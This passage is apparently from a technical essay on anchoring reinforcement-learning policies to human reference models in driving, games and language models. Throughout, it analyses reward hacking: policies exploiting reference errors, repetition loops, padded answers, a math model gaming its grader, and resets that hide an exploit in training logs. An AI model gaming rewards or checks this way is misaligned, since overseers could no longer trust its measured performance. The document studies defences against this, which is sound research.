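Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an anchor on 30 minutes of driving by the cars that collected the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions. But it reached the goal only 73% of the time when it controlled those cars, and 50% when it controlled every car in the same scenes. At 98% accuracy, an episode of 80 steps would contain one or two wrong actions on average. Each wrong action can put the car somewhere no recorded driver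 went, where the anchor's next prediction is likely to be worse.

That matters because the penalty applies wherever the policy goes. A policy that starts out driving at random gets into many positions that people rarely reach, and no recordings show what people would do there. The anchor's failures when it drives by itself are indirect evidence that it predicts human driving poorly in such positions.

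Even so, the policies trained with this anchor reached their goals 93% of the time. The human data was also faulty. Replaying the drivers' reconstructed actions sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the trained policies. People don't drive off the road that often, so much of this error probably came from how the researchers inferred steering and acceleration from recorded positions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) encoded the actions differently and got the off-road rate down to 1.2% for the data-collecting cars.

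The later study varied the amount of human data used to train the anchor and tested each policy among cars that replayed human trajectories. The score is the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving behind the anchor | Anchor's score | Trained policy's score | Trained policy's at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.967 | 2.1% |
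| 30 minutes | 0.371 | 0.968 | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.538 | 0.973 | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.666 | 0.976 | 0.8% |

The policy can learn to drive without an anchor. The anchor mostly changes how it drives, and 30 minutes of data provides most of the benefit. Policies without an anchor finished their routes in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for those with one. Without an anchor, 23% of at-fault collisions happened at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% with one. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, an anchor still reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to between 2.1% and 3.0%.

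So a badly flawed anchor did little harm here, partly because the reward penalizes the anchor's worst faults. It subtracts a point for every collision or departure from the road, both of which a simulator can detect reliably. Because the reward is accurate for those faults even though the reference is wrong, the result is weak evidence about faults that the reward doesn't cover. A standard measure of realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with the 30-minute anchor and then stopped improving, and the researchers suspect that the anchor's quality limited it.

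The form of the penalty probably helped too. Both studies use KL(q||π), the reverse of the usual direction, and divide the actions into bins. If the anchor wrongly puts all its probability on one action and the policy gives that action a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6 nats, compared with 1,297 in the Gaussian example. The later study's coefficient of 0.075 reduces this to 0.35.

Bins also let an anchor have separate peaks for left and right. But the later anchor predicts forward motion, sideways motion and turning independently, which permits another kind of averaging. If half of drivers brake and stay in their lane, and the other half keep their speed and swerve, such an anchor assigns a probability of one quarter to keeping speed and staying in the lane.

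*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having the reference choose among 200 short movements, each combining a direction and a distance. It also used KL divergence in the usual direction, KL(π||q). The reference's quality similarly made little difference to the results. A policy trained with a small reference that scored 0.636 for realism still scored 0.732, about the same as policies trained with better references.

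They also tested rewarding the policy for actions that are likely under the reference, without the KL penalty's term for variety. The displacement error, which measures how far simulated cars end up from the recorded paths, was 14.4 with no anchor, 4.1 with the KL penalty and 21.1 with the likelihood reward. The likelihood reward made the policy less varied and, by this measure, less human than having no anchor. One would expect this, because rewarding ln q concentrates the policy on the model's mode. They also suggest that likelihood is a poor guide when drivers have many reasonable options.

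### Anchors in games

Chess, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy have discrete moves, so a model doesn't need to average different actions, such as steering left and steering right. The harder problem is that strong play leads to positions that are rare in human games, so the reference policy has few examples of them to learn from.

In chess, winning is an exact reward, so an anchor that overrates strange moves does little damage. It is more likely to do harm by underrating strong moves. Suppose people would find the winning move half the time, but the anchor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Always playing that move should produce a KL divergence of 0.7 nats, but with this anchor it produces 6.9. If λ = 0.1 and a win is worth one point, the error adds a penalty of 0.62 points.

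Cooperative games are riskier because a policy's score from training with copies of itself may not carry over to human partners. Cornelisse and colleagues note that agents in Hanabi and Diplomacy can develop private conventions that work poorly with people. Suppose two copies learn to use an odd hint in Hanabi as a code. If people would give that hint once in a million such turns but the anchor assigns it a probability of one in a hundred, always giving it on those turns adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence instead of 13.8. The self-play score overstates how well the code works with people, and the anchor understates how far it departs from human play, so both errors favor adopting it.

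According to the same paper, earlier researchers found that Diplomacy agents coordinated better with people when they were penalized for departing from a human model during both learning and search. Others found that searching for moves under such a penalty produced humanlike play in several games. These findings concern the whole system's play, which can be good even when the human model has large errors. In the driving studies, policies did well even though the human models they were anchored to failed most of the time when driving by themselves.

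## Repairing the reference policy or distrusting it where it may be wrong

Badly flawed human models did little harm in the driving studies, partly because the reward compensated for their worst faults. When developers can't rely on the reward to do this, they can correct the reference policy q or keep it and allow for the chance that it is wrong. Corrections work on known errors, while methods for unknown errors need stronger assumptions and usually restrict good behavior too.

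### Correcting known errors

The simplest correction is to delete bad training examples. If the reference model matches the Europarl translation data, including its blank translations, a policy that always returns an empty translation has a KL divergence of 5.5 nats from it. If deleting 99% of the blanks reduced the model's rate of empty translations in proportion, the divergence would rise to 10.2 nats. At λ = 0.1, an empty translation would then have to score about 1.02 points above the others to become the majority of outputs, up from 0.55. The true gain would probably be smaller, because truncated translations also train the model to stop early. Cleaning also doesn't fix errors that a model makes when its data is fine.

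Developers can also train a model against a specific fault. Unlikelihood training adds the loss −ln(1−p) for tokens that have already appeared in the text, where p is the model's probability of using the token again. People reuse words all the time, so this discourages normal repetition too. DITTO, a method that Xu and colleagues developed after measuring self-reinforcement, targets whole sentences. It repeats a sentence from the training text until it fills the model's input, then applies this loss to each token:

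−ln(1 − |pₙ − c·pₙ₋₁|).

Here pₙ is the token's probability in the n-th repetition, and training treats pₙ₋₁ as fixed. The loss is zero when the token's probability in each repetition is c times its probability in the previous one. The researchers used c = 0.5 for open-ended text and alternated equally between this loss and ordinary training.

They compared the methods on continuations of Wikipedia passages:

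| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Duplicate sentences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, top-p | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 14.5% | 1.40% | 25.7 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.47% | 27.0 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.98% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | 1.10% | – |

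DITTO slightly lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Prediction improved by about 0.05 nats per word. Unlikelihood training made sampled text less repetitive than human text, so the model went from overweighting repetition to underweighting it.

The large gains under greedy decoding are weak evidence about how these models would work in a KL penalty, which depends on the model's full probabilities. With top-p sampling, the ordinary model already repeated itself only slightly more than people do. A more relevant test measured how likely each model was to keep repeating a sentence it had already seen up to 100 times. After unlikelihood training, that probability still rose with almost every copy. After DITTO it dropped rapidly, so the KL penalty would no longer stay near zero for a policy stuck in such a loop.

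DITTO's target is stricter about repetition than human behavior is. If a model met it exactly at c = 0.5, repeating a 25-token sentence once would add at least 17 nats, whereas the 0.02% rate in Wikipedia text corresponds to 8.5. This matters little for a policy that should never loop, but it would hinder one that has to copy text on request.

The method also does little to correct unlikely tokens. The gradient of −ln(1−p) with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, equals p. The gradient for a token with a probability of 0.9 is therefore 9,000 times as large as for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and DITTO's loss behaves similarly when p is small. Training easily changes tokens inside an established loop because they are very likely, but it would barely change an unlikely first step that leads to an overweighted output.

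Another option is to lower the probability of repeated text after training, as many samplers do. Chen and Wang show that the reduction has to keep growing with the number of copies. A fixed reduction of 3 would lower Gemma-2-9B's log-odds of continuing a long loop from 18 to 15, and the penalty for looping under the adjusted reference policy would still be less than a millionth of a nat per token. In their sampling tests on five models, a reduction that grew exponentially with each recurrence left one of 1,800 structured outputs looping to the length limit, compared with 319 under the default settings. The two models they tested for math kept their default accuracy, but they completed only 76 and 62 of 160 copying tasks, down from 126 and 120.

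Developers can also leave q unchanged and subtract points from the reward for a named defect. Under a penalty with coefficient λ, subtracting c points has the same effect as lowering ln q by c/λ for that output. At λ = 0.1, subtracting two points for an empty reply therefore has the same effect as lowering its ln q by 20 nats, far more than data cleaning is likely to achieve. This conversion doesn't apply under a fixed budget, where the deduction helps only if it exceeds what the empty reply gains.

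It is hard to write a rule that covers the defect. A rule against empty replies doesn't cover a reply of "OK." An optimizer can easily meet a formal requirement without writing anything useful, as the small spatial-reasoning models did when they padded their answers with extra pairs of empty tags. A policy that isn't allowed to repeat a sentence exactly might repeat it with a different number each time.

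### Taking the lowest of several estimates

One way to guard against unidentified errors is to use several human models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives an output. Suppose three equally plausible models give an output probabilities of 0.02, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Their average is about 0.0067, so making the output certain requires a KL divergence of 5.0 nats. Using the minimum, 10⁻⁶, raises the requirement to 13.8 nats. If the models agree on everything else, a policy with a budget of five nats could produce the output almost every time under the average, but only about 41% of the time under the minimum.

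Averaging the estimates offers little protection because a single model can keep the average high. However low the other two estimates are, they raise the penalty by at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats above the 3.9 nats from the first model alone. With 99 dissenting models instead of two, the increase would be at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator on the minimum. It starts with a countable set of possible models of the person it imitates, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For every action a, it uses

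ν_α(a) = min ν(a), taken over the models ν that it kept.

These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. The imitator hands the decision to the person with the leftover probability, and the person's action becomes new training data.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference policy. The proof that it works takes one line. If the true human policy h is among the models kept, then ν_α ≤ h for every action, so ln(π/ν_α) ≥ ln(π/h), and averaging over π's actions gives

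KL(π||ν_α) ≥ KL(π||h).

Any policy within ten nats of ν_α is therefore within ten nats of the actual human policy. An action that people never take also has probability zero under ν_α, so no finite budget allows it.

The guarantee holds only if h is in the original set of models and α is small enough. If α is below δ times the prior weight of h, h stays among the models kept at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior weight of one in a million and a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. Nobody knows the prior weight of the true human policy, so designers would have to guess it and leave a wide margin. A smaller α keeps more models, which lowers the minimum and increases the number of requests for help.

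The requests become rarer. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities over an endless run is finite, which is consistent with a probability that falls as 1/√t. At that rate, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each pick specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, giving 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the picks look a hundred times more likely under some other set of probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent for about 487 picks per run, or roughly 4% of the picks needed, and no client quit.

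This approach is much harder to apply to a language model. Suppose disagreement leaves 1% of the probability unassigned at each token. The imitator would then finish a 500-token reply without asking for help less than 1% of the time. A policy that never asks would be at least 5 nats from ν_α, which would use at least half of a ten-nat budget.

Computation is a larger obstacle. The exact method has to track the weights of a vast set of programs, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody knows how to approximate it tractably. They consider a small ensemble of trained models a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses about what people do.

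Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that can run on existing models. It picks one of k models at random, samples an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it returns no output. They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are.

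With the three models above, s = 2 and ten rounds, the suspicious output would appear at most about 5.5 times in 100,000 tries, compared with 667 times for a model picked at random. The average of the s lowest estimates for each output could also serve as a reference policy. But the sampling method depends on the models overlapping. If these averages add up to 0.1 over all outputs, ten rounds end without an answer 35% of the time. That rises to 99% if they add up to only 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models can overlap very little.

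### Errors that all the models share

Taking the minimum of several models' probabilities helps only when at least one model is right, or less wrong than the others. For example, the average negative log-probability of an empty reply is 9.1 nats under LLaMA-7B, 10.9 under Alpaca and 12.9 under Guanaco. It would be at most 10.0 nats under an equal mixture of the three, and at least 12.9 under their minimum. The minimum therefore penalizes empty replies more than the mixture does, but the penalty is still too small if people almost never leave an instruction unanswered.

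Repetition is a harder case because all eleven models in Chen and Wang's tests strongly favored continuing an established loop. Even with the lowest probability estimate among them, a thousand more tokens of looping would add up to only a few nats. Adding more models trained on similar web text would change little. The guarantee for ν_α doesn't apply here, because none of the eleven models is h.

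Dai and colleagues tested the same idea on the reward side by scoring responses with four reward models and using the lowest score. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy beat its starting model in 53% of comparisons after 79 training steps and 52% after 158. Using the lowest score prevented most of the decline seen with a single reward model, even though the four models differed only in their random seeds. But Dai and colleagues note that such models can all overrate the same unfamiliar response.

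The members of an imitation ensemble should therefore differ in more than their random seeds. A model trained with DITTO would be a useful member even if it were mediocre overall, since taking the minimum probability across members could let it increase the penalty on repetitive loops. It would also increase the penalty on legitimate copying, because the minimum keeps every member's mistakenly low probabilities as well as the correctly low ones.

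Taking the minimum across models tightens the penalty wherever the models disagree. Earlier work on robots did the opposite, using Gaussian-process reference policies that loosen the penalty away from the demonstrations, where the reference is uncertain. Loosening makes sense when the reward is reliable and there are few demonstrations, while tightening makes sense when a bad action could earn a high reward.

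### Keeping the policy within supported text

Dai and colleagues turned their test for supported responses into a constraint. Their method changes the value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each choice of token. If the probability β of a token is above zero in the data used to train the reward model, its value is updated in the usual way:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s′,a′)],

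where s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with a added, and γ discounts later rewards. If β is zero, the method sets Q to the lowest value that any sequence of rewards could produce. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, whatever the reward model says about them. For policies that already avoid them, the values of supported tokens don't change. The researchers prove that training under this rule keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

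In practice they used their threshold of 10⁻⁴ in place of zero and gave tokens below it a value of −15. They trained Alpaca-7B with proxy reward models of three sizes. At each size, the gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than with any alternative they tried, including a KL penalty and two kinds of reward ensemble. It also kept rising at KL divergences where the KL penalty alone had failed. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to its starting model 58% of the time after 79 steps and 62% after 158.

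These results show that the constraint protects against a reward model that is wrong about unfamiliar text, but does much less about a wrong reference. It does not penalize overweighted outputs that pass the support test, such as a row of question marks. Under a KL penalty, raising a token's probability from 1 in 5,000 to certainty adds a penalty of 8.5 nats, and doing so ten times in a row adds 85. Developers who replace the KL penalty with a support constraint would therefore lower the penalty on overweighted outputs, which is a good reason to use both, as the published algorithm allows.

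The constraint can also exclude good answers. If about one in a thousand of the tokens people choose falls below the threshold, about 39% of 500-token human answers would contain at least one. A cap on the ratio π/q is also only as accurate as q. Suppose the correct probability of an output is one in a billion. With that value, a cap of 1,000 allows the output in at most one in a million replies, but if q wrongly puts it at one in ten thousand, the same cap allows it in up to 10% of replies.

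Truncating the reference policy with top-p is a related idea with a worse side effect. It removes many errors by ruling out the least likely tokens, but it can also remove the KL penalty for staying in a loop. Suppose the text is in a loop and the reference gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.92. Without truncation, a policy that always continues the loop adds 0.083 nats of KL divergence per token, or 83 nats over a thousand tokens. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the repeated token and rescales its probability to 1, so the same thousand tokens add zero.

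Many loops reach that point quickly. Chen and Wang found that it took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model, for half of the test sentences to have a probability of at least 0.9 at every token. Loops reach it sooner at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, applied before truncation, a probability of 0.83 is enough.

Part of this problem comes from the rescaling. If developers drop the tail without rescaling the other probabilities, the repeated token stays at 0.92 and the 83 nats remain. They should also use a low fixed threshold instead of top-p, because top-p would still remove every token that could end the loop.

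### Learning from the policy's exploits

Optimizing against a reference policy q is a good way to find q's errors. If q mistakenly sends question marks once in 10,000 replies, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 samples from q to see one case. Once a policy exploits that error, nearly every reply from that policy shows it. Developers can collect these replies, have people mark those that no person would send in that context, and train q on the labels.

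How well further training repairs the reference policy depends partly on the loss. More human text would barely help, because wrongly giving an exploit a probability of 10⁻⁴ hardly affects the maximum likelihood loss. Unlikelihood training on the whole reply has the same problem, since reducing the exploit's probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the loss by only 0.0001. A loss that compares ln q for a human reply with ln q for the exploit, where q is the policy's probability for a reply, remains sensitive at these small probabilities. The same reduction changes that comparison by 11.5 nats.

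One could also train a classifier on the collected replies to tell the policy's outputs from human ones. Its log-odds would ideally equal ln(π/h), so subtracting λ times the log-odds from the reward would penalize divergence from human behavior without relying on q.

Adversarial imitation learning already trains policies against a scorer of this kind. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the scorer learns to score the expert's actions high and the policy's low, while the policy learns to raise its own score. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyzes a version that adds a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which can be an ordinary imitation model. Both papers study imitating an expert with no other reward. A policy that is also trained on a separate reward has a stronger incentive to fool the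 scorer.

If the classifier stays fixed, the policy can learn to exploit it like any other learned model. The classifier therefore has to keep training on the policy's current behavior, and it can't learn more about rare human behavior than its data contains.

Each round of retraining also fixes only the errors that the optimizer has reached. If q's largest leak has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the next largest 10⁻⁵, removing the first raises the minimum KL divergence needed for an exploit from 9.2 nats to 11.5. The next policy may exploit the second leak if it scores well enough. Retraining is still worthwhile, particularly if the model generalizes from question marks to similar junk, but it raises the required divergence by only a few nats at a time.

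### Checking whole replies and conversations

A reader of the silent-teacher experiment suggested penalizing odd summaries as well as odd tokens. This can help only if the human probabilities come from a source other than q, such as real human data.

Coarse descriptions make that practical. Nobody can estimate the human probability of one exact conversation, but anyone with enough transcripts can count how often a teacher says nothing throughout. Suppose a policy does so in a share p of its conversations and people do so in a share u. Then KL(π||h) is at least

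p·ln(p/u) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−u)).

Suppose the policy is silent in 60% of its conversations and none of 100,000 human teachers is. Then u, the rate at which human teachers are silent, is probably below 3 in 100,000, so the policy's divergence from human behavior is at least 5.6 nats. This calculation doesn't use the reference policy q, so a measured divergence from q of only 4 nats would show that q is wrong.

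Developers could apply the same check to the length of replies, the share of repeated sentences, or a label that another model assigns after reading the conversation, and deduct points whenever the policy exceeds the human rate. These checks are too coarse to replace the penalty on tokens, because a conversation summarized as "The teacher explained fractions" could still contain gibberish.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the descriptions, and an optimizer can still move to behavior that none of them covers. A model that writes the summaries also has errors. There doesn't appear to be a published test of such a penalty on a language model, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and the comparison with image classifiers.

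### Moving the reference during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. This lets the policy keep improving, but it also carries any exploit the policy has already learned into the new reference.

The optimum after one round is proportional to q·exp(r/λ). If that policy becomes the reference for a second round, the new optimum is proportional to q·exp(2r/λ), and after i rounds it is what a single round would reach with the coefficient λ/i. Suppose q gives an overweighted output a probability of one in ten thousand, the output scores 0.5 points above everything else, and λ = 0.1:

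| Round | Share of replies | Nats from the current reference | Nats from the original q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.36 | 9.2 |

In the third round, the training log would show a divergence of only 0.36 nats, even though nearly every reply is now the exploit.

Yet Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets can raise the true reward. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. A one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78% of the time with resets. Two of the three other models also improved, by 8 and 16 points, and the third stayed at about 82%.

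No fixed penalty coefficient λ matched the resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The researchers think the path that training takes explains the difference. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The proxy reward model was also more accurate on the policy's outputs there, which gave the next round a better starting point.

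On a broader set of instructions, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and slightly worse for two. Penalizing large gradients directly, without any KL penalty, did best at all three sizes. The gradient penalty also helped when a language model graded math answers. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to get high grades but answered only 1.9% of test problems correctly. A KL penalty raised accuracy to 55.5%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%.

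These experiments are compatible with the table above, because a reset keeps whatever the policy has learned, which helps if the reward was accurate in that round but hurts if the policy had begun to exploit it. Ackermann and colleagues measured reward, so their results don't show how human-like the summaries were. Their theory applies to continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and they acknowledge that a policy could settle in a region where the reward is flat but wrong. Long loops might be such a region, since one more repetition changes little.

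If the policy's outputs include an exploit, resetting the reference to that policy would make the exploit part of the reference. Developers who use resets can limit this risk by recording the policy's divergence from the original q and by comparing its outputs with human replies before each reset.

### What a stricter anchor costs

Keeping a policy closer to human behavior can also remove some of the superhuman performance that people want from AI systems. The amount lost depends on the task and the remedy.

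Correcting an overweighted output barely changes the penalty on other outputs. If developers remove a leak with a total probability of 10⁻⁴ and spread that probability over normal replies, the penalty on each normal reply changes by about 0.0001 nats. Taking the minimum across models, by contrast, raises the penalty on anything that even one model considers unlikely. If the output rated at 0.02, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ were a brilliant proof, its penalty would also rise from 5.0 nats to 13.8. Kalai and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable, since the one model that produces work of genius could also be the malicious one.

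Even a reference policy that models human behavior perfectly leaves the optimizer considerable room. A policy that drafts n replies as a person would and submits the best one diverges from that person by at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats. A limit of ten nats therefore lets a policy match the best of about 60,000 human attempts at the same question, which is well beyond what most people achieve, even though a person could have written any of the drafts.

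A limit on divergence from the reference policy becomes too tight when a task needs many unusual steps in a row. Reliably producing a proof with thirty steps that people would each find once in a thousand tries takes 207 nats of divergence. If a program can check the proof, developers can allow that much divergence, or drop the penalty as many reasoning projects do, because a bad proof earns no reward. With a learned reward, 207 nats is also more than 22 times the divergence needed to make a one-in-ten-thousand exploit certain. A system that sends messages or spends money based on a learned reward therefore needs a much tighter limit, and will miss some good ideas because of it.
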